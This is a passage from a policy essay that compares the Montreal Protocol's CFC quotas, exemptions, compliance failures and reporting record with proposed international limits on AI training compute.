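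Both sides have a point, because an industry with few producers is not always easy to limit. A few companies will accept a limit on a product they can profitably replace. But if they and their governments consider the product vital, they will be very hard to persuade, even though they are easy to find.

### Which results count as evidence

Negotiators can learn little about compute budgets from the Protocol's early limits. Rich countries met those limits largely by no longer using CFCs in spray cans and by wasting less, which several had already decided to do. A compute budget would, from the start, restrict something its members want more of every year.

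The phase-out of CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners is better evidence of the quotas' effect, since the replacements were expensive and companies had to develop them by a deadline. It shows that a limit can redirect research if companies believe the limit will stay in place. But under a compute budget, much of the redirected research would go into getting the same capability from fewer FLOP.

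The phase-out in developing countries shows that a treaty can hold countries well below the levels they would have chosen, provided it pays them and penalizes staying out. The payments were manageable because the losses were small. Swanson and Mason put the value of the lost production at $1 billion to $8 billion, most of it in the poorest countries, and by 2025 the Fund had paid out $3.90 billion. If B had to halve its use of compute, it would lose 1 million chip-years each year, worth about $13 billion.

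The treaty's failures may be a better guide to compute budgets than its average result. American farmers had no easy replacement for methyl bromide, and their government obtained exemptions for more than a third of the country's baseline in the first year of the ban. Chinese foam makers went back to CFC-11 after it became illegal. In both cases users valued the chemical and disliked the alternatives, and almost every AI developer would feel the same way about compute.

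A 99% record would be too low for compute, because the missing 1% of the three countries' training compute would be enough for five large runs a year.

The administrative record does carry over to compute budgets. For more than three decades, governments have divided quotas among companies, licensed trade and sent in yearly figures, and by the end of October 2025 all but a handful had reported for the previous year. They did this whether or not the chemicals had cheap substitutes, so their success wasn't limited to the easy cases. The record shows that nearly 200 governments can run a system of national limits, but not that their reports would be accurate enough to reveal a single training run.
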